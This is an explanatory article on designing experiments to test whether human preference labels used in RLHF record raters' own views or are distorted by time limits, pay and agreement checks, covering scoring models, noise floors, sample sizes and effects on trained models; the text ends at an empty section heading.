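# How to test whether preference labels reflect raters' views or their working conditions

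## What a preference label records and what can distort it

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It then writes fluently but reproduces whatever that text contained, including abuse and nonsense. Later stages train it to give answers that people find helpful and safe. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they pick.

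A rater is a person paid to judge AI outputs. A preference label is the rater's recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt, or their rating of one answer. Developers generally treat the label as a report of what the rater thinks. But raters work under time limits, pay schemes and quality checks, and any of these could affect the label, so that it reflects the rater's working conditions as well as their opinion.

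### From a choice to a score

Lambert gives a typical item in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, two chatbots each write one, and the student has to decide which is better. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A rater would read both, click on one and go on to the next item.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank the language model's answers. If several raters judged the same item, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but train on the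 same labels.

Preference labels vary in format. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the lecture slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). Ranking four outputs produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a score *s*, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

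P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Training runs the calculation backwards, from choices to scores. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. If a tight time limit leads 11 of those 73 to pick B instead, the split becomes 62 to 38 and the fitted gap falls by half, to about 0.5. The stored data has no record of which 11 labels changed.

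Developers usually collect one or a few labels on each of many thousands of pairs, rather than 100 on one pair, and the reward model generalises across the pairs. Small distortions can still add up if they are all in the same direction. According to the slides, if raters consistently favour longer or more polite answers, the reward model will favour them too.

### Timers, pay and checks

A time limit can distort a preference label by keeping the rater from reading both answers in full. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a rater needs more than three minutes to read two 400-word answers. If the limit is two minutes, the rater has to judge from the opening lines, the layout or the length. They could then choose an answer that starts confidently but goes wrong in its last paragraph, even though they would have rejected it without the limit.

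Paying per comparison can have a similar effect to an on-screen timer. At $0.50 per comparison, a rater who spends two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns $6. Looking up a doubtful claim lowers a rater's hourly earnings, so the rater may skip the check and prefer the answer with the false claim. Hourly pay removes this penalty but doesn't by itself give raters a reason to look the claim up.

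In an agreement check, the developer compares a rater's labels with those of other raters or its own staff. Coyne recounts that OpenAI set a soft cut-off for InstructGPT at 75% agreement with its researchers. A rater who prefers a blunt answer but expects the checker to prefer the polite one has a reason to record the polite one, particularly if future work depends on agreement. The check can also change the data without changing any individual rater's label, by removing raters who disagree.

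A workflow effect is the change in a label caused by working conditions (time, pay, checks), with the rater and the item held fixed. In the appendix to a position paper in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write r_a(x, c) for the response of rater *a* to item *x* under condition *c*. Their *c* includes timing, wording and the order of the answers, and it can also include pay and checks. A workflow effect is then the difference between r_a(x, c₁) and r_a(x, c₂), where only the working conditions differ, beyond the amount the rater's answers would vary anyway.

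Finding such a difference doesn't show which of the two labels is better. To judge that, the experimenter needs a benchmark. One natural candidate is the rater's considered judgment, meaning the label the rater gives with enough time, information and motive to think. The experimenter chooses this benchmark and decides what counts as enough. It isn't a proven true preference, and researchers dispute whether slower judgments are more genuine.

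### Four kinds of response

Raters may also have no settled preference that working conditions could distort. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences before worrying about how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political questions again after a long interval. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference when asked for it, based on whatever considerations come to mind.

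Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response from this literature. The examples below come from PRISM, a public set of ratings of chatbot answers. In each, one rater scored the same answer more than once on a scale of 1 to 100. The last column gives the paper's classification of 44 such cases.

| Type | What lies behind the label | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A routine reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
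| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot, which can come out differently next time | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task, or a slip in reading or using the scale | A reply that merely repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though not always a settled one | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of insurrection leaders | 63, 85 | 1 |

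Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task or screen raters where they find artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The researchers looked only at items on which a rater's scores had moved by 15 points or more, which excluded steady preferences, so finding a single genuine case doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare. The classification also depends on how they interpreted the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a routine greeting. That reasoning is sensible enough, but another reader might attribute some of the 18 to a slip with the slider. The researchers acknowledge that the categories are interpretations, not observations of what raters were thinking.

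### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues re-analysed two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to hold conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They saw up to four answers from different models in the first turn, then two answers per turn from the model they had scored highest. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. PluriHarms contains no AI answers, so it bears on preference labels only by analogy.

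The re-analysis used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the usual shift within a rater. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both percentages need careful handling. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. Nearly all the rest had the same prompt but different answers, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently. The 44 cases in the table are those among the 65 in which the same model produced both answers. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity cut-off but gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 19.9%. The larger count may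 include many more pairs of different answers to one prompt. The paper also doesn't report how much time passed between the repeated ratings. Some identical answers may even have appeared side by side, since PRISM's later turns drew two answers from a single model.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs make the same request in different words. In each of the other four, the researchers say one prompt should be rated more harmful than the other. By the rule in the paper's appendix, about 106 observations show this expected gap of more than 15 points, but the 35.7% figure still counts them as inconsistent. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. In those pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of observations and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for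 help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

To measure each rater's inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues divided how much the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation among randomly chosen sets of that rater's scores. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers report that removing the high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

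That figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may be the sum of these, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters would then account for 17 changes, or 11.3% of the prompts.

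The measure can also class a careful rater as inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so prompts on one theme can differ a good deal in severity. A rater who scores the mild ones low and the severe ones high will show plenty of variation within the theme. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, on which one or two votes decide the majority, so flips may be less common in ordinary preference data.

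Even on the strictest reading, some people gave very different scores to the same text, but neither dataset can show whether time or pay caused this. PRISM paid all its participants £9 an hour and PluriHarms paid $15, and neither gave some raters a tighter time limit or a different rate. The median PluriHarms participant took 65 minutes over 150 prompts and 60 survey questions, which leaves at most 26 seconds per prompt. Perhaps that was too fast, but there is no slower group for comparison. Comparing the two datasets doesn't help, because they differ in task, participants and almost everything else. In the notation above, the re-analysis can't detect a workflow effect because it compares two responses given under roughly the same *c*, and detecting one requires changing *c* on purpose.

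Inattention could explain some of the inconsistencies in raters' labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. This is evidence against the idea that a few careless people produced all the inconsistencies, and PluriHarms had already excluded 8 of its 108 participants for failing a check. It is weaker evidence against brief lapses. PluriHarms placed three checks among its 150 prompts, and a rater can pass all three and still skim a dozen others. People may also skim more when the content is dull or technical, so inattention could vary with content too. If raters skim because of the pace or the pay, inattention is one way the workflow affects their labels. The paper's appendix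 recommends realistic time allowances and pay that doesn't penalise careful thought. Both seem reasonable, but the re-analysis did not test either.

### Whose judgment the label should match

If an experiment shows that giving raters more time changes their labels, whether the new labels are better depends on what the developer wanted from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgment, give evidence, or hold authority. His paper covers how developers select, instruct and check raters, not time or pay, but each role implies a benchmark for experiments on working conditions.

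On the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves. The benchmark is the labels the designers would give, which they can establish by labelling a sample of the same items. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater's personal taste doesn't matter on this model, even if the rater has thought about it at length. It is therefore appropriate to check raters' labels for agreement with the designers' labels.

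Raters may give evidence about facts, such as whether an answer states the right dose of a medicine. The benchmark is then the correct answer or, where that is hard to check, the verdict of qualified experts, which brings its own difficulties. Agreement between raters is a useful sign, because people tracking the same fact should converge. Raters may instead give evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs. The benchmark is then the spread of opinion in the community, which the developer can estimate from a representative sample. If 30% of people find the words offensive, the right result is 30%, and a rater in the minority is not mistaken. Coyne advises against using agreement scores or designers' labels to check this kind of evidence.

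Authority is the least familiar of the three. Raters settle a question, and their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decision. Being hired as a rater is not enough. Their labels are best compared with their own considered judgment, because no outside label could show them to be wrong. If the developer screens these raters for agreement with its staff, it destroys the independence their authority depends on.

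In practice the role is often unclear, even to the raters. Under the InstructGPT instructions, they had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by company policy, community standards or a personal view. He thinks such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little. It can also spoil an experiment on working conditions, because a rater given more time might change the label after rereading the answers or after reconsidering whose standard to apply. The instructions should therefore name the standard, in the same words for every group.

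Suppose raters given twice as much time switch from the longer answer to the shorter one on a tenth of the items. If the developer wants raters to apply its house style, it should welcome the change only if its designers would also have picked the shorter answers. If the items are about facts, it should judge the change by the answers' accuracy, not their length. If it has promised to let a representative group decide, the labels made with more time better represent that group's decision, even if the designers disagree with them.

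## Planning the comparison: what to measure, whom to assign and how many labels to collect

### The effect on one label and the average effect

An experimenter can't observe a workflow's effect on a single label. If a rater judges a pair of answers under a two-minute limit, the experimenter can't find out what the same person would have picked at that moment with no limit. Showing the pair again later without the limit doesn't reveal this, because the rater has already read the answers and because raters sometimes change their labels even when their working conditions stay the same.

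An experimenter can't observe the limit's effect on a single rater's label for a single item, but can estimate the average effect over many labels. If a label scores 1 when the rater picks answer A and 0 when the rater picks answer B, each individual effect is −1, 0 or 1. If the experimenter randomly assigns raters to work with or without the limit, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average effect. For example, if 62% of the raters with the limit and 70% of those without it pick A, the estimate is −8 percentage points.

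That figure doesn't show how many labels changed. The limit may have moved 8 raters in 100 from A to B, or 20 from A to B and 12 from B to A. The figure also depends on what "A" stands for. If the software shuffles the answers, the longer one is A about half the time, so A's overall share stays at about 50% even if raters usually pick the longer one. The experimenter should score labels by a feature of the answers, such as whether the rater picked the longer one or the one with a factual error, and should choose that feature before collecting the data.

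*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) randomly assigned people to read chatbot answers or hear them in a synthetic voice, using 100 pairs of answers from PRISM. Reading instead of listening changed the average difference between the two ratings in a pair by only 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. But the effect varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the two groups preferred the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Sorting the answers by length was more informative, since longer answers got higher ratings in both groups and the advantage was somewhat larger among readers.

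Another average, the change rate, is the share of items on which the same rater gives a different label the second time, so it counts switches in both directions. To use it, the experimenter needs two judgments of each item from each rater and an estimate of how often the two would have differed anyway.

### Randomising raters, items or sessions

The simplest design keeps each rater in one condition throughout. Someone who never sees a timer can't pick up habits from it, so the conditions stay separate unless raters talk to each other. Broukhim and colleagues used separate groups of readers and listeners for this reason. The drawback is that the experimenter has to recruit many raters. Their preferences differ, and in a small sample one group could by chance include more people who nearly always prefer blunt answers.

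Randomising items within each rater deals with differences between raters. Each rater judges some pairs with a timer and others without it, in random order, so a rater's taste for blunt answers affects both conditions equally. This design works well when a condition's effect ends with the item, as it probably does for the position of the answers on the screen. Time limits are riskier because a rater who has learned to skim the timed pairs may go on skimming the untimed ones, and the estimated effect will then be too small.

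Pay can distort the estimate in the other direction. If some pairs pay $1 and others $0.25, a rater may put less effort into the $0.25 pairs to save it for the $1 pairs. The gap between the two groups of labels could then be larger than the effect of changing the rate for everyone.

One compromise is to assign conditions by session, so that a rater works with the timer on Monday and without it on Thursday, or the reverse, with the order chosen at random. The break gives habits time to fade, but raters keep the practice they have gained. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers' time per item fell by about 16% for each standard deviation of progress through the task, though their ratings stayed stable. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that raters became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as a task went on. If everyone starts with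 the timer, such drift will look like an effect of removing it.

Half the raters should therefore start in each condition. If the estimated effect depends on the order, the experimenter can still compare the two groups using only their first sessions, which avoids order effects but leaves half the data.

Both conditions should cover the same items, whichever unit the experimenter randomises, because otherwise one condition might get more of the easy pairs. The experimenter should also shuffle the order of the two answers, since both groups in the text and audio experiment favoured the answer that came second.

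Data cleaning can undo the randomisation. Broukhim and colleagues excluded raters who preferred a nonsensical answer in an opening check, which removed 7 of 53 listeners and 5 of 53 readers, a small difference. But if a tight timer makes more raters inattentive, dropping everyone who fails an attention check would remove part of the effect under study. The main analysis should include every rater in the condition they were randomly assigned to, and the experimenter can report the cleaned data alongside it.

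### The noise floor

Suppose raters judge some pairs under a timer, then judge the same pairs again without it, and 24% of the labels change. Some would have changed anyway, because raters sometimes change their own label when they judge the same item again under the same conditions. The rate at which they do this is the noise floor. If a comparable group judges the pairs twice with the timer running and changes 14% of its labels, the first group's rate is 10 percentage points above the noise floor.

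The excess slightly understates the timer's effect, because a random change can cancel one that the timer caused. Suppose removing the timer flips a share *w* of the labels, independently of the random changes. The observed change rate is then 0.14(1 − w) + 0.86w, or 0.14 + 0.72w. If the observed rate is 24%, *w* is about 14%.

Researchers rarely measure this floor. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Just 56 of more than 80,000 reported test-retest reliability, the consistency of the same rater over time. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the 2026 paper had measured it either.

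*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates how often people repeat their choice when they compare the same two answers again. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better.

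The sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and wider after accounting for each person making several comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie. Even so, a noise floor anywhere near 32% would hide a modest workflow effect if the experimenter ignored it.

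Raters are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of answers on five-point scales, without saying which answer they preferred. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their scores moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. An average of 0.33 could mean that one score in three moved by one point. Reversing the order makes a pair harder to recognise, but it also changes a condition, so the measured floor includes any effect of position.

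Having a rater label the same item again also shows whether an unusual label was a lapse or a settled view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of a label into the shared meaning of the item, its difficulty, the rater's lasting interpretation of it, the rater's general tendencies, and momentary influences such as tiredness. With only one label per rater and item, researchers cannot separate the lasting interpretation from the momentary influences.

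They applied their framework to a task in which four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. Two months later, the same raters reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the labels themselves. Still, many labels that looked like errors against the consensus apparently reflected views that the raters stood by.

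The choice of items to repeat affects the floor. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters re-scored 250 texts for subjectivity. Scores changed most on texts where the raters had initially disagreed most, but they also changed somewhat where the raters had nearly agreed. In the second round, the two raters agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own earlier scores. Selection could explain this, because texts with large disagreements are likely to include many where a rater made a mistake in the first round, and raters seldom repeat such mistakes. An experimenter who repeats only disputed items will therefore overestimate the floor for ordinary ones, so it is better to choose the repeats at random.

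The interval before a repeat also matters, because raters may remember what they picked after a few minutes, and their views may have changed after several months. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeats take time and money, and that raters can become careless and lower their standards as they tire. Raters may also learn from the work in between. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied how people's competence developed by having them label the same texts before and after a main task.

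For these reasons, a noise floor from an earlier project is a poor substitute for one measured in the current experiment. To measure it, some raters should repeat their judgments under unchanged conditions, after the same interval and the same intervening work as the other raters.

### Random answers and directional shifts

Working conditions can add random answers, which pulls choice shares towards 50% (dilution), or they can move labels towards one kind of answer, such as the longer or more confident one (a directional shift). Developers can often offset dilution by collecting more labels, but extra labels don't correct a directional shift.

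Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of dilution. With probability *q*, which they write as η, the rater treats the item carefully. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If careful raters pick A with probability *p*, the share of hurried raters who pick A is:

q × p + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q(p − 0.5)

With q = 0.4, the share picking A falls to 62% on an item where 80% of careful raters would pick A, and rises to 42% on an item where only 30% would. Both shares move 60% of the way to 50%. For the first item, the Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.49, but A still has the higher score.

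If *q* is the same for everybody and above zero, dilution can shrink a majority almost to 50% but can't reverse it. A majority that reverses under time pressure therefore suggests a directional shift.

The test works best when it includes both pairs on which careful raters prefer the longer answer and pairs on which they prefer the shorter one. Suppose A is the longer answer in both examples and the timer, instead of causing coin flips, adds 10 percentage points to the longer answer's share. The shares become 90% and 40%. The second item alone would not show which effect occurred, because 40% is hard to tell apart from the 42% that dilution produces. The first item would, because dilution lowers its share to 62% and the shift raises it to 90%.

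Some reversals will occur by luck. If the true hurried share for A is 62% and the experimenter collects ten labels, B wins a majority about 13% of the time. Estimating one item's share to within 10 points takes roughly 96 labels, which is usually too expensive. A cheaper method is to group items by the size of the careful majority in one sample of raters, then compare the groups' shares in fresh samples with and without the timer. The samples must be fresh because some items enter the high-share group by luck, and their shares would fall on a second measurement even if the timer had no effect.

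The rule can fail when raters who favour A and raters who favour B differ in how often they label carefully, and this could mislead a careful experimenter. Suppose 60% of raters favour A but label carefully only 20% of the time under the timer, while the 40% who favour B label carefully 90% of the time. Raters who favour A pick it with probability 0.6, because 20% of their labels are careful and half of the remaining 80% go to A by chance. Raters who favour B pick A with probability 0.05. A's overall share is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 38%, so most labels favour B even though 60% of raters still prefer A.

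The general formula for A's share is:

0.5 + q̄(p − 0.5) + Cov(q, favours A)

Here q̄ is average attention, and the last term is the covariance between a rater's attention and whether that rater favours A. It is zero if attention is unrelated to opinion. In the example q̄ is 0.48, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.048 − 0.168, which is again 38%.

Some evidence suggests that raters' opinions are related to how carefully they label. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating). Neither the measure nor the dataset is ideal for this purpose, but the correlation is large enough that researchers should check whether raters with different opinions are equally attentive before assuming so.

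One check is to sort raters by the labels they gave with ample time. In the example, those who favoured A still pick it 60% of the time when hurried, and those who favoured B still pick B 95% of the time. Both groups mostly keep their original choice, which fits coin-flipping at a different rate in each group. If the raters who had favoured A mostly picked B when hurried, coin-flipping could not explain it. A weak shift towards A or B might still leave both groups mostly keeping their original choice, so this check can miss it.

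Repeats under unchanged conditions also bear on attention. Liu and colleagues, who propose such self-consistency checks as a basis for pay, allow for some wavering even in careful raters. If a careful rater gives the same label twice with probability 1 − δ/2 and a careless one does so half the time, the overall chance of agreement is:

0.5 + q(1 − δ)/2

A noise floor of 14% means 86% agreement, so q(1 − δ) is 0.72. The repeats can't show whether the rater is attentive 72% of the time and never wavers, or is always attentive but wavers a good deal, because both would give this value.

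The formula also assumes that a rater is either careful on both judgments of an item or careless on both. If attention instead lapses independently on each occasion, two judgments from a rater with a steady view agree with probability (1 + q²)/2, and the same 14% floor implies that *q* is about 0.85. An experimenter who reports *q* should say which assumption they used.

### How many labels to collect

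Take the two change rates from before, 24% when the timer goes and 14% when nothing changes. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. An approximate formula for the number of labels in each arm, meaning each group in the experiment, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.24 and p₂ = 0.14, the bracket is 0.1824 + 0.1204, and *n* is about 238. Each of these 238 labels is a repeat, so the raters must already have judged the same items once.

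The formula assumes that labels are independent, but each rater supplies many, and a rater who often changes labels on some items will probably do so on others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the intra-rater correlation, or how similar one rater's results are to each other. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each arm needs about 463 labels instead of 238.

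| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per arm | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 238 | 238 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 345 | 35 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 463 | 24 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 820 | 17 |

Long sessions reduce the number of raters to recruit but increase the total number of labels needed. At a correlation of 0.05, an arm with fewer than 12 raters can't reach 80% power, however many labels each rater provides. Randomising items within raters removes much of the need for extra raters and labels, because each rater serves as their own comparison, but it brings back the risk of contamination.

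The inputs are guesses until a pilot provides estimates. If the noise floor were 32%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, detecting a rise to 42% would take about 362 independent labels per arm, or 706 with 20 per rater. Smaller effects require far more labels. Detecting a rise from 14% to 19% would take about 861 independent labels per arm, or roughly 1,680 with 20 per rater.

An experimenter who wants an average effect should spread the labels over many items, so that a few odd pairs don't dominate the result. Drawing conclusions about particular items requires several raters per item. For text, Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single rater's scores at 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of an average over about nine raters at 0.74. Those figures are for scores of single answers, and the difference between two answers' scores is often less reliable than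 either score. Nine raters may therefore not be enough to establish which answer in a close pair people prefer.

### Following the labels into a trained model

A difference between labels matters to a developer mainly if it affects the trained model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed how to trace the effects of randomised labelling conditions through to trained models. They varied the layout of the task, not time or pay, and their raters judged tweets rather than pairs of answers, but the procedure would also suit an experiment on preference labels.

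The researchers took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection, including some that earlier raters had agreed on and some that they had disagreed on. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Raters stayed in their version and judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Every tweet received three sets of labels in every version.

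The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. Each model was a copy of BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results, so that random variation in training would not be mistaken for an effect of the layout. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to tweets with and without the label and come from a test set that pooled labels from all five versions.

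| Version | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
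| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them think more about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers regretted not including a sixth version with the options in reverse order.

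Each rater gave about 49 labels of each kind, so with an intra-rater correlation of 0.05 the design effect would be about 3.4. With standard errors adjusted for this, the 7.4-point gap in offensive language between A and E and the 6.7-point gap in hate speech between A and D are both more than five standard errors. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech between B and C is only about one standard error, although Kern and colleagues report a much stronger result for it (t = 5.93). This rough calculation ignores any precision gained by comparing labels on the same tweets, but the gap between B and C still looks less secure than the others.

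The trained models differed modestly, by at most 3 points of accuracy for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. They also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. Comparing the models' predictions is more informative. Kern and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For hate speech, alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from different versions, but 0.75 to 0.84 between the predictions of models trained on them. Training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement, as one would expect if a lot of it was random.

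For offensive language, the models trained on versions B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the model trained on version A at only 0.68 to 0.75. This looks more like a systematic difference that passed from the labels into the model.

Someone adapting the procedure to preference labels would train a reward model on each arm's labels, again several times, and compare which answers the models score higher in unseen pairs. Kern and colleagues tested their models on labels from the same five versions, so their accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts those raters' labels, not which version produced better labels. A test of working conditions should also include pairs labelled to the developer's chosen benchmark, such as raters' considered judgments.

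Kern and colleagues suspected that raters tired in versions D and E, where they went through the same tweets twice, but did not test for it. The small decline that Beck later found over the course of a task fits that suspicion but could also reflect a changing standard. In their 2026 course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter add that a label can move towards or away from the judgment on the previous item. They advise developers to shuffle the order of items across raters, pilot the task and record the time spent on each item.

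Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned preference raters to text or audio, but they did not train a reward model on each group's labels. They found 53% agreement between readers and listeners. That figure needs a baseline, because two separate groups of nine readers would also disagree on some pairs. Only the disagreement beyond that level is due to the change from text to audio.

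## Changing how long raters have

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that randomly assigned different time limits to people comparing answers from language models, but the search used only one wording and may have missed relevant studies. Broukhim and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how preference labels change with time on the task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters under psychological strain favour answers that offer emotional validation, but notes that showing this would require direct evidence from raters or a controlled labelling experiment. The methods for varying time and most of the evidence currently come from tasks with correct answers and from experimental economics.

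### Setting the limits

The experiment starts with a pilot in which raters have no time limit and the software records how long they take on each item. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, paid people in the United States and India to judge how relevant news articles were to a search topic. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, reports that the median judgment took about 13 seconds without a limit. The mean was about 25 seconds because a few judgments took around ten minutes, presumably while the rater was doing something else, so percentiles are a better guide than the mean.

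The percentiles also show how many judgments a cap would interrupt. In the American pilot, about a fifth of judgments took longer than 32 seconds and about 70% took longer than 7.6 seconds, so a 30-second cap would have interrupted roughly one in five and a 7-second cap more than seven in ten. That share affects how many labels the experiment needs. If a cap interrupts a fifth of judgments and changes a quarter of those labels, it changes 5% of all labels. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise of that size, from 14% to 19%, takes about 1,680 labels per arm with 20 labels per rater.

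An experimenter should test several time limits, because comparing only two won't reveal where extra time stops making a difference. Suppose 70% of raters pick the longer answer with one minute, 62% with two, 58% with four and 58% with eight. The percentage stops falling somewhere between two and four minutes, so the developer could reasonably allow four. An experimenter who tested only one and two minutes would see an 8-point difference and not know whether two minutes was enough.

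The limits should also depend on the length of the text. At 240 words a minute, a 50-word prompt with two 200-word answers takes about 113 seconds to read, and the same prompt with two 400-word answers takes about 213. A two-minute limit would leave a few seconds to spare on the first item and cut off nearly half of the second. Any effect of the limit would then be mixed up with an effect of length, which is a problem if the experimenter wants to know whether hurried raters favour long answers. Setting the limits at half, one and two times the reading time avoids this. These limits are about 56, 113 and 225 seconds for the shorter item, and 106, 213 and 425 for the longer one.

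Reading time is only a starting point, since raters may not read everything even when they have time. Maddalena found no correlation between judging time and article length, which suggests that many people skimmed for signs of relevance. If a pilot with preference labels gives the same result, raters are probably skimming even without a timer, and a cap near the full reading time will have little effect on them.

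The clock should start only when both answers are complete on the screen. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists a model's response speed as a possible influence on votes. Using answers written in advance removes that influence.

When raters are paid per item, making them spend longer on each one also cuts their hourly earnings. Paying every group the same hourly rate removes this difference, though the results then apply most directly to hourly work.

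### Reading, weighing and waiting

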